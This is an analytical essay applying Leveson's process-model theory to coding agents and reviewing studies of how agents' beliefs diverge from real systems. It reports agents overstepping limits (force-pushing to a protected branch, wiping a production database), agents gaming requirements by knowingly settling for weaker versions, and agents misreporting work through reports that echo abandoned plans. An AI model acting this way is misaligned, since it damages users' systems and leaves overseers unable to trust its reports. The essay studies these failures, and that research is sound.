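# How a Coding Agent's Beliefs About Its Task, Codebase and Constraints Diverge from the Real System

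## What a process model is and where a coding agent's is held

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads and edits files, executes commands, gets the results and chooses its next step, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and returns the output.

A coding agent acts on what it takes to be true about its task and the software it is changing. It may act as though a function has two callers when it has five, or as though a database is a test copy when it holds customer records. Control engineers call the set of such beliefs a process model. A belief here is content that guides the agent's actions as if it were true, and the word implies nothing about consciousness. A divergence is a difference between the process model and the real task, the real system or the real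 effect of an action. Divergences are hard to spot because an edit can be valid code, or a command can run without error, and still do damage. Safety engineers knew this pattern long before coding agents existed.

### The control loop

A process model, as the term is used here, is a concept from a theory of accidents by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. She introduced the theory in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and developed it in the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The theory's basic unit is a loop in which a controller sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about that process. Drivers, thermostats and air traffic control centres are all controllers.

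A controller contains a control algorithm, which picks the next action, and a process model, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe in their handbook for safety analysts as the controller's "internal beliefs used to make decisions". In one of their examples, the controller believes the car is in Park when it is in Reverse. In his slides for *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (2018), Thomas lists the contents of a process model as the current state of the system, the ways that state can change, and the relationships that have to hold among the system's variables. A process model therefore includes predictions and requirements as well as the current state.

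Older hazard analysis attributes accidents to component failure. Engineers divide a system into components, estimate how likely each one is to fail, and combine the estimates. This works if components behave the same way together as they do apart, which Leveson and Thomas argue is no longer true of systems full of software. In such systems, an accident can happen even when every component satisfies its requirements. A common cause is a controller that takes an action suited to a different situation from the one it is in, because its process model is "inconsistent, incomplete, or incorrect" (Thomas, 2024, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*).

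In this theory, a false belief is only one possible cause of an accident. Sensors can fail, decision rules can be flawed, and a correct command can fail to reach the process. Thomas lists several ways a belief can end up false. It may be a default that predates any feedback. The controller may never update it, update it too late, or stop updating it too soon. The feedback itself may also have been wrong, in which case the controller formed a false belief by updating correctly on what it received.

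### Lufthansa 2904

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 flying as Lufthansa 2904 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards to slow an aircraft, are dangerous in the air, so the A320's software kept them locked until sensor readings indicated a landing. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the rules. The reversers unlocked only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which required a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The ground spoilers, wing panels that destroy lift, needed either that compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots at both gears. The wheel brakes followed a separate rule based on wheel speed.

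The pilots had banked the aircraft to the right against a crosswind, and the right gear touched first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The left gear did not register until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the crew could not use the spoilers or reverse thrust, and they could not override the lock. The wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died.

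The commission found the aircraft serviceable, and Thomas comments that the software "operated exactly as designed". The braking logic used strut load and wheel speed to infer that the aircraft was on the ground. That inference works when a landing promptly puts weight on both legs, which this landing did not do. According to Thomas, Airbus later changed the inference by cutting the required load from 6.3 tons to 2, without changing the hardware.

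The official commission blamed the crew more than this account suggests. It gave the cause as their incorrect decisions and actions, and treated the design of the braking system as a contributing factor. The crew had landed about 20 knots fast, with a tailwind well over the limit, when they could still have gone around. These findings are compatible with Leveson's theory, because the pilots were controllers too. The commission concluded that the bounce of the right gear gave them the false impression that both gears were down. The pilots' process model was therefore wrong in the opposite way to the software's, since they believed the aircraft was firmly on the runway while the software treated it as still flying.

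### The same loop in a coding agent

Commercial coding agents are large and often closed, so a small one is easier to follow. Valente built a small agent, Ark, for teaching and research (*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, 2026). It has 1,471 lines of Python, 18 of which make up the main loop.

At the start of each pass, the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the language model can see at that step. In Ark, the context consists of standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's task, a project file named AGENTS.md if there is one, a short summary of the files the agent has read and the searches it has run, and the last four steps with their output. The model replies with a single tool request, which can be to list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, or finish. The harness carries out the request, records the output, and builds a new context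 for the next pass. To finish, the model submits a patch, a set of line-by-line edits, which Ark applies to a copy of the project once the user approves. Production agents have far more tools, and many of these agents change files and run commands throughout the task.

In Leveson's terms, the language model and its harness together are the controller, tool calls are the control actions, and tool output is the feedback. The controlled process is the codebase and anything else the agent's commands can reach, such as a database or a cloud account. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of hazard analysis to a coding agent, modelling it as a controller of a company's codebase. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kapravelos and Xu, 2026) proposes the method for tool-using agents in general.

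A coding agent gets most of its feedback on request, whereas the A320's sensors reported automatically. The agent learns what a file contains by opening it. It uses its existing process model to decide which files to open, so if it believes a function has only two callers, it has no reason to look for a third.

One of Ark's two failures on Valente's ten test tasks is an example of this. The task was to rename a public search function and update its usages. Ark changed the definition and the visible unit test but missed other imports and call sites, so one module still depended on the old name. The visible tests passed, but the hidden tests stopped with an import error. This was a single run on a small model, gpt-5.4-mini, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents make the same mistake. Proving that a wrong belief caused the failure would also require a separate test.

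### What the agent has in place of the system

A little notation makes the gap precise. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a study of coding agents that operate a robot arm, writes the loop as two equations. Without the robot's camera images they reduce to:

a_t = π(h_t)

s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)

The state s_t consists of every file, database row and running process in the system at step t. The history h_t holds the user's instruction and all the messages and tool outputs so far. The agent π chooses an action a_t based on the history, and T describes what happens in the world as a result.

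The state s_t appears only in the second equation. The agent chooses its action based on the history, but the world's response depends on the state. Suppose a production database and a test copy give identical answers to every query the agent has made. The states differ but the histories are the same, so if the right action differs between the two databases, the agent can't tell which to take. A better π could help only by choosing to make another observation first.

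Real agents are worse off than the equations imply, for two reasons. First, the language model receives only the part of h_t that the harness selects. Ark's context holds four steps and its tasks took 7.1 tool calls on average, so on a typical run the earliest output was no longer in context by the end. Second, T includes only the agent's action. In a shared repository, colleagues and other agents also make changes, so an observation that was accurate at step 5 can be false by step 20 with nothing in the history to show it.

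To choose well, the agent needs estimates of s_t and T. These estimates, together with its understanding of what it is supposed to achieve, are its process model. The loop doesn't require the agent to write any of this down.

### Four carriers

An engineer can point to the condition that represented "on the ground" in the A320, but a coding agent has no such variable. Its process model is spread across four places, and each goes wrong in a different way.

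The first is the language model's weights, the numbers set during training. They hold general knowledge, such as what a command does, how a popular library behaves, and how projects of a certain type are usually laid out. While developing Ark, Valente noticed that the model sometimes wrote patches for files it had never read. Its beliefs about what those files contained had to come from general expectations and hints in the context. Thomas catalogues this as the default belief, the one in place before any feedback. Such a belief may be wrong because this project differs from most, or because a library has changed since training ended. Valente's remedy was a line in the system prompt that requires the model to read every file before modifying it.

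The context is the second carrier of the agent's process model, and it can be incomplete or out of date. Agent designs add tool output to the prompt "as factual context" (*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, 2026), so a directory listing from forty steps ago can appear beside a recent one with nothing to show which is still accurate. The context also loses information. Four steps after Ark reads a file, the contents are gone, but Ark's summary still lists the file as read, and the system prompt discourages reading it again unless information is missing. Other harnesses summarize long sessions, and Carlucci and colleagues point out that such summaries lose information.

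Instruction files are project files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness loads as instructions. They typically record conventions and the commands for building and testing. Ark's system prompt tells the model to follow them as local guidance, so a false line in one is especially hazardous because it works as an order. The line may well have been correct when somebody wrote it and become false because the code changed and nobody updated the file.

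The last carrier is saved notes, which an agent writes in one session and reads in another. Ark has none, and every run starts with an empty memory. Valente suggests saving that memory to disk so that the agent can resume interrupted work and reuse what it has learned. But a saved note can become outdated. It can also be mis-scoped, meaning that it is true in one place or environment but applied in another where it is false. And a guess saved in one session may read like an established fact in a later one if the agent did not also record what it was based on.

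The carriers can contradict one another. The weights may hold a library's old interface while a file in context uses the new one and AGENTS.md names a version between the two. No step in Ark's loop reconciles them, and all of them influence the language model's next tool call. Correcting one carrier also doesn't correct the others. For instance, rereading a file refreshes the context, but a saved note that misdescribes the file will be loaded again in the next session.

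### Four objects of belief

Whichever carrier holds them, a coding agent's beliefs are mostly about four things: what the task requires, how the system now works, which constraints apply, and what an action will do. This list follows Thomas's fairly closely, except that it splits his required relationships into task requirements and constraints, because a user's request and a standing prohibition usually reach the agent from different people at different times, and the agent can be right about one and wrong about the other.

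Ark's renaming job involved all four. The task was to change the name everywhere, including in places the user did not list. At the time, the system used the old name in more files than the agent changed. A constraint in the system prompt barred the agent from editing any file it had not read in that run. The agent also had to predict an effect of applying the patch, which was whether every module would still load.

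Any of the four carriers can hold any of the four objects. An agent that runs the wrong test command may have picked it up from the habits of other projects in its training data, from output early in the session, from an old line in AGENTS.md or from its own notes on a different repository. The correction has to be made in a different place for each source, even though the mistaken command looks the same.

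## When a failure comes from a wrong belief

Ark's rename seems to have failed because the agent had a false belief about which files used the old name, but the same import error would have occurred if the agent had seen the other files in a search result and left them out anyway. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell such cases apart for saved notes, which it calls records. An experimenter corrects the suspect record, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the agent acts differently.

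### The definition

A record has a value, a scope (the place or environment it applies to), a date and a source. Before the agent acts, the harness retrieves a set of records S and adds them to the context. We write P(S) for the action the agent then proposes, with the task and all other inputs fixed.

A record r is decision-critical if changing or removing it alone changes the proposal:

P(I_r(S)) ≠ P(S)

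Here I_r(S) is the same set with only r altered. A decision-critical record may be perfectly accurate, so defects need a separate definition. Let r̂ be the record the agent retrieved and r* the currently valid record of the same fact. Let v give a record's value, and let A(r̂) be 1 if the record's scope and authority cover the current task and 0 if they don't. Then r̂ is defective, written D(r̂) = 1, if

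v(r̂) ≠ v(r*) or A(r̂) = 0

In words, the value is wrong now or it doesn't apply here. Finally, J(o) is 1 if the outcome o completes the task without breaking any safety condition, and 0 otherwise. With r̂ in the context the agent proposes â, and with r* in its place it proposes a*. The failure comes from the record if

D(r̂) = 1 and â ≠ a* and J(o(â)) = 0

The paper's example concerns a branch, one line of development in a shared repository. Teams protect important branches against force pushes, which overwrite a branch's history on the server and can erase colleagues' work. The agent has a saved note that the branch is unprotected, but the branch is protected, so the note is defective. With the note in its context, the agent proposes a force push. With the note corrected, it proposes a pull request, which lets colleagues review the changes before anyone merges them. The proposals differ,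 so the note was decision-critical. A force push to a protected branch breaks a safety condition however good the code is, so J = 0.

The definition doesn't require a* to succeed, so a record can count as the cause of a failure even if a correctly informed agent would have failed in some other way. It can also miss a cause when two carriers contain the same false belief. If AGENTS.md also lists the branch as unprotected, the agent may still force-push when only the note or only AGENTS.md is corrected, in which case neither would count as a cause. Peng and colleagues leave interacting records to future work. Chance is another problem, because the same context can produce different actions on different runs. An experimenter also can't replace a belief in the model's weights the way they can replace a note, so they would have to state the correct fact in the context and hope that the model uses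 it.

### Wrong, missing, stale and mis-scoped beliefs

The branch note may have been wrong from the start because the agent misread the repository's settings. It may be stale if the branch was unprotected when the agent saved the note but an administrator has protected it since. It may be mis-scoped if it correctly describes a developer's private copy of the repository but the agent applies it to the company's shared one. There may also be no note, in which case the agent relies on its general assumptions about branches.

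These defects need different checks. A date can help expose a stale note, but not one that was wrong from the start. Knowing that a note came from a trusted source doesn't show whether it is still current, as Peng and colleagues point out, because the environment can change while the note stays the same. An agent can miss a mis-scoped note even after rechecking the settings, if it checks those of the private copy.

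When a belief is missing, there is nothing to inspect, and the formal definition doesn't cover the case because there is no r̂ to compare with r*. But the same kind of experiment works, which here means adding the missing fact and checking whether the action changes. For Ark, that would mean adding a list of every file that uses the old name and running the task again.

### Old facts in real sessions

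To see whether agents reuse invalid information in ordinary work, Peng and colleagues sampled 100 sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of logs from developers who opted in and work in public repositories. A language model searched the sessions for chains with four parts: an earlier fact, a later action that depended on it, evidence against the fact, and a visible consequence. It found 60 such chains. The researchers checked the quoted turns and their order, and kept 40. The consequences in these included failed tasks, corrections by users and unsafe changes.

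Peng and colleagues rightly call these "candidate" chains, since nobody reran the sessions with the fact corrected to see whether the agents would have acted differently. The sample also came mainly from one family of agents.

### Repairing the record

StateWise, the system Peng and colleagues built, steps in after the agent has proposed an action with outside effects and before the harness executes it. It works in this order:

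1. It alters one relevant record at a time and has the agent plan again, to find the records on which the proposal depends.
2. It checks whether those records are still valid. If a machine can observe the fact, as with branch protection, StateWise runs a read-only query. If only the developer knows the answer, it asks a specific question.
3. It writes corrections back to the store, keeping the old value and the new evidence as history, and the agent plans again.
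4. A separate check compares the new proposal with the safety conditions and permissions. If the proposal fails this check, or if a record is still in doubt, StateWise stops without acting.

The main test ran an agent using GPT-5.6-sol on 150 executable cases. The agent was supposed to perform an operation in 125 of them and stop in the other 25. In each case the experimenters left one record correct, made it wrong or removed it, and kept the rest of the setup the same.

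| The one record | Correct and safe outcomes | Required operations completed | Cases with an unsafe action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0.0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, with StateWise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 0.0% |

The agent got 121 cases right (80.7%) when its record was correct from the start, and 58 (38.7%) when one record was false. Only that record differed, so the false record accounts for a net loss of 63 cases. The agent failed another 29 cases even with the correct record, and those failures need a different explanation. Repair with StateWise raised the success rate from 38.7% to 93.3%, which shows that the intervention works but doesn't isolate the effect of the false belief. The repaired agent did better than the one whose record was correct all along, so StateWise must do more than restore one fact. Its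 additional checks and questions probably help too.

Removing the wrong record cut unsafe actions from 42.7% to 9.3% of cases but hardly made the agent more useful, as it still completed only about a third of the required operations. Deleting doubtful notes doesn't give the agent the correct information it is missing.

Asking for approval before each action had a similar effect. The agent took no unsafe actions but got only 36.0% of cases right. In another comparison, the experimenters told the agent to inspect the workspace and refresh its information. It did so in 105 of 150 cases and got 42.0% of the 150 right, compared with 88.7% for StateWise.

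Blocking a bad action also leaves the false record in place, where it can affect later tasks. Peng and colleagues ran 32 sequences of four tasks each, clearing the conversation and workspace between tasks but keeping the saved records. An agent that started from a wrong record got 1.0% of the later tasks right without StateWise and 92.7% with it, about the same as an agent that had correct records from the beginning.

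These results come from favourable conditions, with simulated developer answers and one planted defect per case. Someone also has to specify in advance which parts of an action depend on which records, and how to check them.

### How often it happens

The benchmark measures the damage a false record does once it is there. It can't show how often wrong beliefs cause failures in practice, because the experimenters decided how many errors to plant. Measuring that frequency requires data from ordinary work.

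*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. The agent had misdiagnosed the codebase or its state in 11.6% of these episodes, misread the developer's intent in 27.0%, and broken an explicit constraint in 38.3%. An episode could fall into more than one category.

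These figures are shares of the failures that developers complained about, not a rate of belief-caused failure. They leave out errors that developers never noticed or fixed without complaint. In 26.9% of episodes, the cause was unclear from the logs. When a language model assigned a cause, it matched the experts' label in 72% of a checked sample.

Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of the broken constraints to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. This is a residual category, so it may include several causes, but it suggests that many failures don't begin with a missing fact.

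### Poor choices with correct information

Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for cases in which a model has the right information but fails to act on it. Sometimes the model fails in execution. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write out a correct algorithm and then can't carry it out. In other cases, the model chooses badly. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) argues that an agent's choices should be compared with those of a decision-maker that lacks exactly the same information, because otherwise ignorance gets counted as bad judgement.

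*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies specification satisficing, in which an agent working on a programming task considers an option that meets a requirement, then commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's term for taking an option that seems good enough.

In one task, the agent had to extend cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. When some fields failed to convert, a method named refine was supposed to fix them with new data and preserve the fields that had already converted. The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, as the task required. It then switched to a design that could overwrite converted fields, and wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The resulting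 code failed two of 69 tests.

Here the agent reinterpreted the requirement. Wang and Zhang also describe agents that decide some situations will never arise, settle for a weaker version of a requirement, or weaken one requirement because it seems to conflict with another.

By the time the agent wrote the code, it had come to believe that overwriting a field can count as preserving it. The task doesn't support that premise, so this is a wrong belief of a sort. But the agent had the right reading available and argued itself out of it. If missing information were the problem, supplying the information again should help. Wang and Zhang ran a similar experiment while testing their remedy.

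The remedy, SATISFIX, interrupts the agent just before it writes code. The agent receives a message, presented as coming from the task's maintainers, saying that the maintainers may revise the task description. It is asked where it concluded that it could depart from a stated requirement, what it chose and why. The agent can report such a choice as an adviser to the maintainers, without having to regard it as a mistake. It then receives an apology and learns that the maintainers didn't write the first message and that the task hasn't changed. Finally, the agent lists alternatives to each reported choice, checks them against the task description and finishes the work.

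On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, SATISFIX raised GPT-5.6-Luna's average success rate over four runs from 44.3% to 50.2%. The average gain across three models was 5.1 percentage points. On the 51 hardest tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the average gain across five models was 7.1 points.

In single runs on DeepSWE, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 43.4% of the tasks unaided and 49.6% with SATISFIX. When the researchers instead repeated the task description and asked the agent to look for mistakes in its plan, it solved 44.2%, one task more than it solved unaided. Rereading the requirements made almost no difference, so a lack of information doesn't explain the failures that SATISFIX fixed. Success rates varied by about three points from run to run, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

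Most of the gain came on the 61 tasks where GPT-5.6-Luna had reported satisficing. The agent solved 55.7% of these with SATISFIX and 47.1% without it, compared with 42.3% and 40.9% of the other 52 tasks. But when DeepSeek V4 Flash reported three or more satisficing choices in a task, its solve rate was lower with SATISFIX (44.4%) than without it (54.2%).

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen and Mündler (2026) attribute agents' needless edits of already-fixed code to a bias towards action. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code usually reported that an instruction file conflicted with the code but followed the file anyway.

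### Evidence of what an agent believed

Telling a wrong belief from a poor choice requires evidence of what the agent took to be true. An action alone is ambiguous. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* that a bad move may come from misjudging the situation, preferring the wrong outcome, or failing to use correct information. Actions are much better evidence of beliefs when an experimenter changes one input and compares the results, as Peng and colleagues did.

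A forecast that the agent writes before acting is also good evidence, because the agent can't fit it to a result it hasn't seen. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to predict before each action whether a test will pass and whether the command will exit cleanly. Execution then shows whether the predictions were right. This works only for predictions that execution can check, so nothing verifies the one-sentence summary of the situation that the agent also writes.

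An agent's forecasts can show that its beliefs are badly wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time.

Researchers can also probe an agent while it works. *Theory of Code Space* (2026) describes pausing an agent at intervals and asking it to write out its understanding of the codebase as structured data. Another kind of probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained such classifiers to detect whether the code an agent was editing would currently pass its tests. The best scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

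A model may not be using information that a probe shows it has. Okcu and colleagues had a small model, gpt-oss-20b, move through a maze described in text. In three cases they describe, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. They also recorded 682 points at which the model changed its preferred move while reasoning. At least one of its six answers about the maze changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, at only 14 of those points.

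In that experiment, pushing the model's activations directly towards a chosen move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no better than pushing them in a random direction. When the researchers instead added a sentence to the model's reasoning stating that its second-favourite move was correct, the model switched to that move in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how strongly it had favoured another move. A small model in a maze is very different from a coding agent in a large repository, but the result is a reason to take written reasoning seriously when it precedes the action, as it did in the cattrs task.

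An explanation requested afterwards is the weakest evidence. The model produces it through a new computation on a context that already contains the action. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that this computation is not guaranteed to draw on whatever drove the original decision. The model could build a plausible story from the action alone.

This could easily happen in the branch example. Suppose the agent force-pushes and the developer asks why it did that to a protected branch. The agent learns from the question that the branch was protected. Any reader of the conversation would then guess the explanation "I assumed it was unprotected," whether or not the agent had a note saying so.

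Agents' reports on finished work also have a known bias. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' stated plans and final reports with logs of what they did. The further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents reviewing their work afterwards tended to be worse at telling success from failure than agents forecasting the outcome beforehand, although the difference was not always significant.

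Models may have some access to their own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they can sometimes describe their internal states accurately, in an artificial setup where researchers inject concepts into their activations. But the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness, than at predicting other models'.

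An explanation can still suggest what to test. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes changing one factor in the prompt and checking whether the explanation reflects that factor's effect on the decision. The same caution applies to the explanation an agent gave after deleting the production database of PocketOS, the startup in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Someone would have to correct the belief the agent named and rerun the decision in a safe copy of the system to find out whether that belief caused the deletion.

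## Wrong beliefs about the task

A coding agent usually learns its task from a short message. The writer may have left out much of what they want, or may be describing a bug that a colleague has already fixed. An agent that takes such a message at face value starts with a false belief about its task.

### Building from an incomplete request

Freelance software jobs are useful for studying misunderstandings because a client's first message rarely covers everything and there is often no existing program to consult. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real jobs on the marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra read the conversations between client and freelancer and extracted the requirements that mattered for delivery, including some the client had only implied. Two reviewers with industry experience then checked the tasks.

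The agent under test gets the client's incomplete opening request and a workspace with some files and data. It can question a simulated client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the full requirements but answers only what the agent asks. A second instance of GPT-5.6 Luna checks each reply before the agent sees it. The agent decides when to stop asking questions and gets no more help after that.

At that moment, Li and colleagues freeze the agent's context and start two separate runs from it. In the first, the agent builds the software and passes only if every acceptance test succeeds. In the second, it writes no code and answers roughly five questions about what the client wants. GPT-5.6 Luna, this time acting as judge, marks the answers against reference answers. The runs have to be separate because the agent could learn a requirement from a question. For example, if it is asked which cancellations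 qualify for a refund, it learns that some don't.

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67 of the 100 tasks and scoring 87.5% on the questions about requirements. Its failures were usually partial, since it met 88.5% of requirements on average across all tasks, which implies about two thirds in the 33 tasks it failed. GLM-5.3 Flash had the lowest pass rate, 39%.

To measure how much the questions helped, Li and colleagues also ran two cheaper models, once with no client to ask and once with the full requirements given at the start.

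| Tasks passed | No questions | Questions allowed | Full requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The share of the gap that Luna closed by asking is

(49 − 6) / (75 − 6) = 43 / 69 = 62.3%

The same calculation gives 51.5% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Luna still failed 25 tasks when it had every requirement, so missing information can't explain those failures. Luna lost a further 26 points, from 75% to 49%, because it didn't get some requirements from the client or misunderstood the ones it got.

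The 6% probably makes guessing look worse than it would be in a real job. The acceptance tests depend on a specific way of starting the program and a specific output format, so an agent that makes a reasonable but different choice fails. A human client might have accepted some of those choices.

The agents stopped asking questions early. When they ended the conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 33.6% to 53.7% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. The agents' process models were also wrong about some requirements that the client had fully disclosed, even though the correct information was in the context. The agents answered 2.8% to 6.4% of the questions about these requirements incorrectly and another 2.4% to 14.9% incompletely. These errors were a smaller problem than the agents' failure to ask enough to fully extract the other 46% to 66% of the hidden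 requirements.

Agents also failed to implement some requirements that they had explained correctly. These made up 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, depending on the model. In one task, Luna stated that malformed historical data should raise an error, while a valid but empty history should produce empty results. But its code began by converting the input to a list, which turned an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list, so the program returned empty results instead of an error. Asking the client more questions would not have prevented this. The failure also differs from the cattrs case, where the agent knowingly settled for something other than what the task required.

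### Requirements the user doesn't know about

Unlike most users, the simulated client in SWE-Clar knows everything about the job. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 100 real sessions from the SWE-chat logs. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later turned out to be necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself.

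The running example is an online shop where checkout keeps timing out. The user asks for a retry module that attempts the payment again. But the request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, and only the response got lost. An agent that builds what the user asked for will charge customers twice. To avoid this, the agent has to read the logs, because the user also believes the payments failed and would confirm the request if asked.

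Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a benchmark of 64 tasks with five requirements each. The agent can discover all five from the code, from records or by running experiments, but the user's first instruction covers at most two. With the full specification, the eight strongest models completed 61% to 83% of tasks. With the partial instruction, their completion rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 64.1% to 10.9%. The best result on partial instructions was 28.1%, from MiMo-v2.6-Pro.

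The researchers audited 100 failed runs. In 25 of them, the agent made up a rule in place of one the project documented. In 21, the agent ran a replay that printed the violation, but it never fixed the problem. In 10, it implemented the user's mistaken belief even though the project's records contradicted it. In many of these runs, the agent could have looked up the evidence or already had it in context.

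After each failed submission, the simulated user described a consequence, such as an order charged twice. The strongest models fixed 45% of the reported problems in the next submission and 15% in the one after, but did not fix the other 40% in either. Most often they repaired only the case the user had mentioned and left the underlying rule broken.

Making the agent write a plan first didn't help. Liu and colleagues tested this with three models. One completed the same share of tasks as it had without a plan, and two completed fewer. The planning agent often stopped exploring too early, so its plan covered only part of the job.

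Agents told to treat the user's message as evidence about the task met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first submission than agents told to treat it as the complete specification. This difference probably overstates what a developer would gain by adding the first instruction, because the comparison agents were explicitly told to infer nothing.

### Whether agents ask without being told to

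SWE-Clar's prompt tells the agent to clarify the task before starting, so its results don't show whether agents ask questions without being told to. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested this on 500 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests checked by human engineers. The agent received either the full issue or a short summary that omitted much of the detail, such as error messages and code. A simulated user had the full issue and could answer questions. Without an explicit prompt to interact, the models almost never asked any, even when a great deal of information was missing.

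Vijayvargiya and colleagues then tried prompts that encouraged questions increasingly strongly. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened issues. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, it failed to ask about 18%, and it asked needlessly about only 3% of the complete ones. With that same prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked about 93% of the complete issues, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked about anything. The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so its results would understate the performance of an agent that explored for longer before asking.

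These models date from 2024 and 2025. Slightly newer models also asked few clarifying questions on ambiguous programming problems. *ClarifyCodeBench and the Clarification Gap* (2026) reports an average of 0.70 rounds of clarification per problem for GPT-5 and 0.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An agent may also discover halfway through a job that information it needs is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) designed 300 tasks around this situation, half of them software changes and half database queries, and removed or obscured three to five facts in each. In one task, the agent must count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without being told what "quick" means. The agent has a tool for asking a human questions, and the tool returns a missing fact only if the question is about that fact.

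Agents rarely spot these gaps from the task description alone. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the description. An agent that asks all its questions before exploring would therefore miss most of the gaps.

| Solved in at least one of three attempts | Full information | Agent must ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% |
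| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% |

The benchmark's design makes these drops steeper. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, and an agent has to resolve every gap in a task to pass it. No model resolved more than 36.2% of the gaps in the software tasks. An agent that resolved each of four gaps independently at that rate would resolve all four less than 2% of the time. The share of gaps resolved is therefore a better measure of how well the agents ask than the share of tasks passed.

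Trinh and colleagues think the agent did worse on the software tasks because they looked familiar. The agent could fill a gap in what it knew about the task with a default belief from the model's weights about what projects usually do, and it did so even when this project needed something else.

The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of the cases that Trinh and colleagues classified as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

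Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, split the work between an agent that watches the session for signs of missing information and another that explores the repository and edits the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair resolved 69.40% of shortened SWE-bench Verified issues, compared with 61.20% for a single agent. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the study for practitioners, adds that the same model resolved 54.80% when it couldn't ask and 70.40% when it had the full issues. The pair therefore closed 14.6 points of the 15.6-point gap between those two results.

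This looks far better than the HiL-Bench results, but the two studies chose their tasks differently. In more than half of the shortened issues, the agent could work out the missing details from the code and solve the issue without asking anyone. Trinh and colleagues deliberately excluded tasks like that. An agent loses less by not asking when it can find more of the missing information in the project.

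### What a question costs

A question takes up a developer's time, and if the developer is away it can hold up the job for hours. A silent assumption is free when it is right and can ruin the whole job when it is wrong. Suppose the assumption is wrong with probability p and a wrong assumption costs L. Suppose also that the person can supply the correct answer with probability q, and that asking costs c. If a correct answer prevents the loss, asking is worthwhile when

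q · p · L > c

In the payment example, the user doesn't know about the lost responses, so q is close to zero and the agent should read the logs instead of asking. HiL-Bench removes facts that nobody could guess, so p is close to one and the agent should nearly always ask.

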